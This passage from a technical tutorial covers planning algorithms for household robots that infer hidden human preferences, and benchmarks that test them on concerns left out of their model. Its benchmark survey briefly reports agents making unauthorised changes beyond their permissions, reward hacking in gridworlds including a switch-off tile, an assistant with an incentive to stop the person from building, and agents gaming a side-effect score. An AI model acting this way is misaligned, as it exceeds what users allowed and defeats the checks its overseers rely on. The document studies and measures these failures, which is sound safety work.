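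Hindsight optimisation assigns no value to the information in an answer. Suppose the robot's belief that the person minds the jigsaw is 0.2, asking has a reward of −1, and waiting a moment has a reward of −0.1. The method treats θ as known after either action, so it scores asking at 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 = 8.4 and waiting at 0.8 × 9.9 + 0.2 × 6.9 = 9.3. The routes score 6 and 7. The robot therefore waits, and if the person does nothing informative, the next calculation is identical and it waits again. It never asks while another way to delay has a smaller penalty. Without one it would ask, but it would also ask a question with a meaningless answer.

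In shared control, it hardly matters that the planner does not act to gather information, because the person's joystick input supplies it constantly. Javdani and colleagues even count this as an advantage, since the robot will not work against the user to learn more. For the household robot, the engineer can use the Bayes-risk rule separately to decide when the robot should ask.

Fern and colleagues also favour short-sighted rules for assistants, and prove a guarantee for one of them. The guarantee covers assistants that offer help, such as a shortcut to a folder, which the person accepts whenever it suits her goal. At each step the assistant makes the offer most likely to suit her goal, given the prior probabilities of the goals still possible. Each rejection then rules out goals that make up at least half of the remaining probability, so with 1,024 equally likely goals, the person rejects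 at most ten offers on average. The guarantee requires that a wrong offer does no harm, so it would cover a robot that opens doors for the person but not one that drives over her jigsaw. When Fern and colleagues added a search several steps ahead to their short-sighted rules, it improved performance slightly but increased computing time significantly.

These methods also need the set of goals and a model of the user's policy in advance. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that earlier planners assume the agent knows how the environment responds as well, and sets up the problem without any of these assumptions.

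### POMDP-lite

When the hidden variables never change, a planner can keep most of an MDP planner's speed and still have a reason to gather information. In *POMDP-lite for Robust Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, Chen, Frazzoli and colleagues (2016) define a POMDP-lite as a POMDP whose hidden variables are constant or change in a fully predictable way. They prove that it is equivalent to a set of MDPs, one for each value of the hidden variables. The tiger problem is a POMDP-lite if it ends when the agent opens a door, but not if the tiger then moves behind a random door and the problem restarts.

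Their algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Average the rewards and transition probabilities over the current belief, which gives a single MDP.
2. Add a bonus to each action, equal to a constant c times the expected change in the belief. The change is the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new probabilities.
3. Solve this MDP with a quick search, treating the belief as fixed, and take the best first action.
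4. Update the belief from what happened.

Suppose the robot believes with probability p that the person minds, and asking her would settle the question. The expected change in belief from asking is then 4p(1 − p), which is 0.64 at p = 0.2. With c = 2, the bonus is 1.28, which exceeds the penalty of 1, so the robot asks. Once it has the answer, the bonus disappears and it sets off.

The bonus measures how much the robot would learn, even if the answer could not change its plan. With c = 2, the robot asks when p is between 0.15 and 0.85, but it should ask when p is between 0.06 and 0.67. At p = 0.1 it drives across without asking, although asking would gain a net 0.7. At p = 0.7 it asks, although taking the hall at once would be slightly better. No value of c fixes both errors, because raising c widens the range at both ends.

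Chen and colleagues report that the algorithm handled problems with up to 10²⁰ states and outperformed the leading general solvers of the time on them. They also prove that it is near-optimal on all but a limited number of steps. This guarantee requires c to be of the order of |S|²|A| / (1 − γ)², which is about 50 billion for the household's 10,000 world states, five actions and γ = 0.9. In practice, engineers tune c by trial.

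*Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Hsu and Lee, 2018) used POMDP-lite for a simulated car that has to change lanes, cross an intersection or merge near a human driver. The hidden variable was whether the driver was aggressive or conservative. To learn how each kind of driver reacts to the other car, the researchers had ten people each drive eight times in each style in a simulator. Looking up those reactions in a table kept planning within 0.33 seconds per step.

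When it had room to do so safely, the car edged forward to see whether the other driver would yield, and it reached its goal sooner than a car that didn't explore. When the cars were close, exploring this way led to many near-misses. The researchers then multiplied the bonus by a number between 0 and 1 that estimated how safe an expert driver considered each manoeuvre. This number started at about 0.01 for an untried manoeuvre and rose to 0.5 after five demonstrations. With this change, the car had significantly fewer near-misses. All the comparisons used simulated drivers, with 200 runs per scenario.

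A household robot needs similar restraint, because it could also learn θ by driving across the carpet to see whether the person objects. The engineer could give the bonus only for questions and for movements that somebody has approved.

### POMCP and DESPOT

POMDP-lite doesn't apply when a hidden variable changes at random, such as whether the jigsaw is still on a carpet the robot can't see. POMCP and DESPOT solve general POMDPs online. They plan only from the current belief, so they don't spend time on beliefs the robot will never reach. They also start afresh at each step, so they can use a model that has just changed.

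POMCP builds a tree of possible futures by simulation:

1. Draw a complete state, including θ, from the current belief.
2. Simulate a run from there. Within the tree, choose actions that have done well so far or that the search has rarely tried.
3. On reaching the edge of the tree, add a node and finish the run with random actions.
4. Add the run's total reward to the average for every action along the way.
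5. When time runs out, take the action with the best average.

POMCP needs only a simulator of the model. It handles large numbers of states well but large numbers of actions poorly, because each action adds another branch to the search. Malik and colleagues therefore had to adapt it before it could solve their larger assistance games. Chen and colleagues (2016) add that POMCP can be too greedy, abandoning a good plan after a few unlucky simulations, and that its worst-case performance is very poor.

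DESPOT reduces this risk by fixing the random events in advance. It draws a set number of scenarios, each determining how every sequence of actions would turn out, and searches for a plan that does well across all of them. With three actions, five observations and a search ten steps deep, the full tree has 15¹⁰ branches at the bottom, about 577 billion. DESPOT's tree with 500 scenarios has at most 500 × 3¹⁰, about 30 million, and bounds on the value of each branch let it skip most of them. In the 2010s, researchers used DESPOT to drive an autonomous vehicle through a crowd, and it was part of the system that won a 2015 robot demining competition.

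Sampling may miss a rare but serious human concern. Suppose crossing the carpet gains 3 over taking the hall, but with probability 0.001 the carpet holds an object whose loss would amount to 5,000. Crossing then averages about −2, so the robot should take the hall. With 500 scenarios, there is a 61% chance that none contains the object, in which case the robot drives across. An engineer can draw the harmful case in half of the scenarios and give each of those a weight of 0.002 to keep the averages correct.

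A robot that stores its belief as a set of sampled states can also lose a concern permanently. If it keeps 1,000 samples and there is a 0.001 probability that the person minds something, there is a 37% chance that no sample includes that concern. Later evidence can't bring it back, just as Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. With only 1,024 preference combinations, it is safer to calculate their probabilities exactly and use samples only for looking ahead.

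### AssistanceZero

A list of 1,024 combinations covers only a tiny fraction of the things people might want built, cooked or tidied. *AssistanceZero* (2025) was the first method to scale assistance games to goal sets too large to list. Its assistant helps a person build a house in the computer game Minecraft without seeing the design. The grid has 1,100 locations and ten types of block. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs and more than 20,000 actions, while earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

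The method combines tree search with a neural network that takes in everything that has happened so far. The network outputs promising actions for the assistant, the expected future reward, and predictions of the person's next action and her design. The search uses these predictions to simulate what might follow. Training alternates between playing many games with a simulated person and adjusting the network to match the search's choices and the actual outcomes.

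A network can't store a probability for each of 10⁴⁰⁰ designs, so it predicts the type of block at each location separately, which takes 11,000 numbers. These are enough to calculate expected rewards, because the reward counts correct and incorrect blocks one at a time. An engineer can use the same method for a home robot. If each concern adds its own penalty, calculating a route's expected reward takes only ten probabilities, one per concern, although the belief update may still need probabilities for combinations of concerns.

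The researchers first tried PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from rewards without planning. They tested every assistant with the same simulated person, on designs that neither had seen in training:

| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of the design built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| Best version of PPO | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |
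| AssistanceZero without search during play | 158 | 27% |

The assistant trained with PPO learned early on that placing blocks usually led to mistakes, so it did almost nothing. The researchers made it more active by rewarding it only for its own blocks, but they warn that such an assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from building so that it can do the work itself. The last row of the table shows that search helped during training, but the trained network did equally well without it, so each decision needs only one pass through the network.

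The simulated person also had to resemble real ones. Models that chose actions to maximise reward finished 99% or more of a house within ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people, but predicted people's actions badly. Models that only imitated recordings of people predicted actions well but finished at most about 40%. The best assistants were trained with a simulated person that combined imitation and search and built at roughly the human pace. It was based on recordings of only 18 games by five people.

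In a study with real players, each person built the same house alone and with each of several assistants. With AssistanceZero, they needed significantly fewer actions than alone, and they rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper got 1.7, and an expert human helper got 4.0. Players were impressed that AssistanceZero removed other wrong blocks like the one or two they had removed themselves. To use this approach in a household robot, the engineer would need a simulator of the house, recordings of people in it and a large, realistic collection of things they might want.

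### Preferences that change

Point-based value iteration, POMCP and DESPOT can handle a preference that changes if the engineer gives θ a small probability of switching at each step. POMDP-lite can't represent a random switch. Chen and colleagues expected their driving robot to cope with such switches because it replans at every step, but they didn't test this.

For repeated tasks with changing preferences, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning algorithms for both players. In the long run, they earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which would mean fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem whose solutions are easy to check.

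But learning is slow. The average shortfall from that 63% shrinks with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on how to interpret sequences of her actions, it takes only four times as many. The person also has to follow her half of the algorithm, which means recalculating a joint plan from all her past preferences. The results are therefore a better guide to what is achievable in principle than to how well a household robot would do.

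### Matching the algorithm to the problem

An engineer should start from what is hidden, whether it changes, and whether the robot gains by asking. If the person has already written her wishes as rules about certainty, the search over belief thresholds can take minutes beforehand, and the robot then only has to check the rules. For other problems, the choices are:

| Problem | Algorithm to try | When the computing happens | What to watch for |
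|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed preference that the person's ordinary behaviour reveals | Hindsight optimisation | One MDP per preference beforehand, then a weighted sum for each decision | It gives questions no credit, so check for them separately |
| Fixed preference, and asking or probing is worthwhile | POMDP-lite | A search at each step (0.33 s in the driving study) | The bonus needs tuning and can reward unsafe probing |
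| Changing preference or hidden objects, up to about 1,000 states | Point-based value iteration | Beforehand, then a look-up | It has to run again whenever the model changes |
| Changing preference or hidden objects, with more states or a model that grows during operation | POMCP or DESPOT | A search at each step, for as long as the robot can wait | Samples can miss rare, serious concerns, and many actions slow the search |
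| Continuous positions | Hindsight optimisation, or POMDP-lite with a few discrete actions | As above | Hindsight optimisation needs a value function for each goal |
| A person who adapts to the robot or teaches it | The modified Bellman update, inside a point-based solver or POMCP | Beforehand or at each step, depending on the solver | It may expect teaching that real people don't do |
| Too many possible goals to list | AssistanceZero | Long training beforehand, then one pass through a network | It needs a simulator, recordings of people and a realistic collection of goals |

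## Testing a planner on concerns withheld from it

Once a planner runs fast enough for the robot, the engineer has to check whether it protects things its model leaves out. The robot's own reward doesn't measure this, since the original household robot recorded 10 for every trip over the jigsaw. The engineer can instead build a simulator that includes concerns missing from the planner's model and use it to measure the harm to them.

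### The procedure

1. List the concerns that people report for the task.
2. Set some aside for tuning the planner, and never use them in the test.
3. Pick one or more of the rest at random and remove them from the planner's model.
4. Keep them in the simulator, which goes on scoring every violation.
5. Run the planner alongside two others, one that knows every concern and one that ignores preferences and maximises the task reward.
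6. Repeat with other concerns removed.

Surveys are one source for step 1. *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (2025) takes its tests from Behavior-1K, a survey-based collection of household activities, and keeps the chores on which people's preferences typically differ, such as tidying and packing. Incident reports add concerns that people would not think to mention. Saisubramanian and colleagues keep a public repository of these reports. They also describe a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea that caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a problem that emerged only after deployment in Asia.

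The engineer should test each concern twice, once with only the preference removed and once with the map feature removed too. In the first test, the map still marks the jigsaw, so a side-effect penalty may protect it. In the second, the robot has to rely on the person's behaviour, her answers or her veto.

Shah and colleagues built their test rooms on the same principle, giving each one a true reward and a specified reward that omits part of the true one. But for every method they compared, they tuned the weight between the specified reward and the caution term. Step 2 prevents that kind of tuning on the concerns used to score the planner.

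The planner also shouldn't receive a hint that something is missing. In one prompt, *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) describes the robot's goals to a language model as an underspecified subset of the human's and requests the rest. This tests whether the model can guess the missing goals, but not whether it would detect without the hint that any were missing.

### What to record

Suppose the test withholds the jigsaw from a planner that lists only "wants speed" and "wants quiet". The person cares about the jigsaw, so they always walk through the hall. Over 100 deliveries, the planner drives over the jigsaw 25 times before the poor fit between its list and the person's behavior leads it to ask five questions, each with a penalty of 1. After that, it uses the hall.

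| Planner | Task reward per delivery | True reward per delivery | Trips over the jigsaw | Questions | Probability of each detour under the best listed preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores preferences | 10 | −10 | 100 | 0 | – |
| Under test | 7.70 | 2.70 | 25 | 5 | 0.27 |
| Knows every concern | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.9998 |

The planner under test gets more task reward than the planner with full information, so ranking them by task reward alone would put them in the wrong order. On a scale of true reward where a planner that ignores preferences scores 0 and one with full information scores 1, the planner under test scores (2.70 + 10)/17 ≈ 0.75.

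The other columns guard against misleading results. A robot can avoid harm by never leaving its charger, which lowers its task reward, or by asking about everything, which raises its question count. The last column shows whether the robot had evidence that its list of preferences was wrong. Here the list fits the evidence worse than a coin flip would. If the fit is poor and the robot never asks, the detection step needs work. If the fit is good and the robot still does harm, a listed preference is accounting for evidence that the missing one produced.

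### Gridworlds and SafeLife

Two older benchmarks test for side effects that the task doesn't mention. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) gives each small grid a reward that the agent sees and a hidden performance function. In the side-effects grid, a box blocks the way to a goal. The agent earns 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step. The performance function also subtracts 5 if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, where nobody can get it out.

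According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the direct route scores 45 on the visible reward and 35 on the hidden one, while the safe detour scores 43 on both. The agent must give up 2 visible points to avoid a hidden 10-point penalty. The paper also tests language models that receive a one-bit warning when the hidden score falls below the visible one. With the warnings, both models found the detour. When they learned from the reward alone, one of the rules they wrote for themselves was "Never move away from the goal's direction." The tests with warnings don't fully withhold the concern, because even one bit reveals something about it.

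*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests agents in worlds designed to be too varied to memorise. The worlds are grids that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow, move and die. The agent earns points for building some patterns and removing others. Neutral green patterns, often fragile, lie in between and earn no points. The benchmark has 100 fixed test levels of each type.

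The side-effect score is the earth-mover distance between the final world and one in which the agent did nothing, meaning the least total movement that would turn one into the other. Moving one cell by one square counts as about 0.2, moving it five squares as 0.76, and destroying it as 1. Agents trained only on the task reward performed well but caused large side effects. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that nobody should train on the side-effect score, because an agent would then learn to do well on the score rather than to avoid side effects in general. A household version would also need a different distance, since moving every piece of a jigsaw by a few centimetres would ruin it but count as very little movement.

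### Benchmarks since 2025

No single benchmark has replaced these two. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts two benchmarks of agents' safety behaviour in 2023 and describes the field as "highly fragmented" by early 2026, with the fastest growth in 2025.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text for language models. They left the rules out of the prompts, partly because the benchmark may have been in the models' training data. In one grid, a tile may switch the agent off, and a safe agent doesn't avoid the tile. One model got close to the best hidden score, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the tile for an item to collect. An engineer should therefore read some of the runs behind a good score.

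For household robots, the closest successor is *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026). It extends the simulator's POMDP with a health value from 0 to 100 for every object and for the robot. Force, heat and liquid beyond an object's limits reduce its health. *OopsieVerse* scores completion and safe completion separately on 32 tasks. GR00T, a general-purpose robot model from NVIDIA, opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but without damage in only 4%.

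Balaji and colleagues also trained policies on demonstrations from which they had removed the damaging ones. In 20 trials on a real arm, 15% were unsafe, compared with 75% for a policy trained on demonstrations collected without damage feedback. However, someone has to set each object's limits by hand, and physical damage is only one kind of concern. For example, a robot could push a jigsaw puzzle apart without damaging any of the pieces.

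*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) scores agents on whether they stay within their permissions rather than on whether they cause harm. Each of its 201 office tasks specifies which changes the user has authorised, and any other change counts as a violation. Across 11 language models, 15.2% of runs included an unauthorised change. Two models that reached the goal about equally often (87.6% and 88.1%) had violation rates of 23.9% and 7.5%. The rate was highest, at 38.8%, for ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first.

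This approach suits unmodelled concerns because nobody has to list what people mind. For a delivery, the engineer would authorise changes to the battery level and the positions of the robot and the box, and count all other changes. The count would include changes to the jigsaw if the simulator contains one, but it wouldn't measure how much anyone minded them.

*HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much fuel an agent will use to avoid killing animals, though its task never mentions that the agent may kill them. A household version would lower the value of the hall route step by step and record when the planner starts crossing the jigsaw.

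All of these depend on the simulator. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) notes that a simulator's modelling error looks the same as the agent's behaviour, and that simulation has predicted real robots' results on short tabletop tasks but not yet on long household activities.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose the planner completes n independent runs without a violation. If the true violation rate is r, the probability of this is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 0.05:

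r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.00. With n = 300 and no violations, the bound is 0.99%, which supports a claim of "below 1%". One violation in 300 runs raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The bound applies only to the concerns in the test, in the proportions tested. If the 300 runs cover ten withheld concerns equally, each concern has 30 runs and its bound is about 10%. The runs give no bound for a concern that nobody put into the simulator.

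The runs also have to be independent. Ten deliveries in each of 30 simulated households may be closer to 30 independent runs than to 300, because a planner that misreads one person will probably misread her every time. *Task Success Is Not Enough* allows for this by treating its 47 task templates, rather than its 201 tasks, as the independent units.

Whether 1% is low enough depends on the harm. If each violation loses 17, a 1% violation rate loses an average of 0.17 per delivery. If the carpet might hold something whose loss would be 5,000, the short route, which gains 3, is worth the risk only if the violation rate is below 0.06%. Showing that takes about 5,000 runs without a violation.

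### Why the simulated person needs a different model

A simulated person generated from the planner's own human model is easier to build, but she has only the preferences on the planner's list. She therefore has no withheld concerns for the planner to harm, and her behaviour always fits the model.

This short cut also hides mistakes about listed concerns. Suppose the planner does list the jigsaw, starts with a probability of 0.2 that the person minds, and assumes β = 0.5. It watches her walk to the study once and then takes whichever route she took. The planner stays the same in every row below, and only the simulated person changes:

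| Simulated person | Drives over the jigsaw, if she minds | Takes the hall needlessly, if she does not mind |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's own model | 0.02% | 18% |
| More error-prone (β = 0.1) | 15% | 43% |
| Can step over the jigsaw | 82% | 18% |
| Always collects the post from the hall | 0% | 100% |

If the engineer tests the planner in its own model, 300 runs have a 94% chance of producing no violations, and the engineer would then report a violation rate below 1%. But real people can step over a jigsaw. The planner assumes that anyone who walks across one scatters the pieces, so when a person steps over it carefully, the planner takes this as proof that she doesn't mind them being scattered.

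Simulated people can also be too helpful. *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025) tests whether household assistants learn preferences such as "use non-dairy milk" by asking, and its simulated user answers from a complete list of her preferences. A real person may forget to mention the jigsaw when the robot asks, so the simulated one should sometimes forget too.

A simulated person can be unrealistic even if she has a separate model. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) uses one synthetic preference profile per benchmark, and states that this doesn't test whether the profiles resemble real people's preferences. Before trusting any of these rates, the engineer should replay recordings of real people and check how probable their behavior is under the simulated person's model.

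### Varying the human model and the dynamics

The table above is a small sensitivity test. A fuller test would also include a person who thinks only a step or two ahead and a person with false beliefs about the house.

Theorists disagree about how much errors in a robot's model of a person matter. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions are continuous, a robot can infer a badly wrong reward even if the person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model. Their proof uses a person who differs from the model at exactly the actions the robot observes, which is unlikely in practice. They also prove that the expected squared error in the reward weights is at most proportional to the average difference between the real and assumed behaviour, provided both are log-concave in the weights. Log-concavity roughly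 means that once a rising reward for chocolate has made someone prefer it to vanilla, a further rise never switches her back. In their experiments, which included human data, small errors in the model did not produce large errors in the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors. They measure error by whether two reward functions rank policies differently. The distance between reward weights can be a misleading measure, because doubling every reward changes the weights but not the best plan. An engineer can avoid this problem by reporting how much true reward the robot loses when it acts on the reward function it inferred.

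The physical model should be tested in the same way. Suppose the planner's model includes the person's concern for the jigsaw, but gives the robot only a 10% chance of clipping it on the short route. That route is then worth 10 − 20 × 0.1 = 8, which beats the hall's 7. If the wheels slip more than expected and the true probability is 20%, the short route is worth only 6, and the robot should have taken the hall. The better route changes at 15%, so the test should include probabilities above and below that.

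### How errors in a learned POMDP reach the reward

A robot that learns its transition and observation probabilities from data will get them slightly wrong. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, bound the effect on a reward learned from people's choices between pairs of runs. The errors first distort the robot's beliefs. After t steps, the expected belief error is at most

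(1 − αᵗ)/(1 − α) × B(δ_O + (3 − 2κ_O)δ_T/2), where α = (1 − κ_T)(4 − 3κ_O).

Here δ_T and δ_O are the errors in the transition and observation parameters, and B caps the size of the model's features. κ_T is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and κ_O is the corresponding overlap for observation distributions. With κ_T = 0.8 and κ_O = 0.5, α is 0.5. If B is 1 and both errors are 0.01, the belief error is at most 0.04 on average, however long the run.

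The result requires α to be below 1, which is hard to satisfy in a house. Suppose the only hidden fact is whether a jigsaw is on the carpet, and a camera reports it correctly 80% of the time. Then κ_O is 0.4, and α is below 1 only if the carpet switches between clear and covered with probability above 0.32 at every step. A jigsaw that stays out for days fails this condition, and so does a fixed preference θ in the hidden state, for which κ_T is 0. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be conservative when the state changes slowly. The belief may still be accurate then, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

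The belief errors then carry over into the reward weights. Leaving out constants, the error in the weights is at most

√d/(ρ√N) + Tε/√ζ + √ζ.

- The first term is statistical error, with d features and N comparisons.
- The second is model mismatch, with runs of T steps and an average belief error of ε.
- The third comes from regularisation, a correction of size ζ that keeps the estimate stable.

More comparisons shrink only the first term. Zolnouri and Cayci set ζ so that the other two are both of the order of √ε, so halving their sum requires cutting the belief error to a quarter. The factor ρ shrinks exponentially as runs get longer. If a run's total reward can range from −5 to 5, ρ is about 1/22,000, so the bound is more useful for how it scales than for its numerical value.

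An engineer can look for this shape in simulation by fitting the reward to 100, 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. If the error levels off above zero, more questions won't help. The engineer can then rerun the fit with the simulator's true probabilities. If the error keeps falling, the learned dynamics caused the plateau. If it still levels off, the cause is probably the human model or a missing feature. The theorem doesn't cover a missing feature, because it assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot already has.
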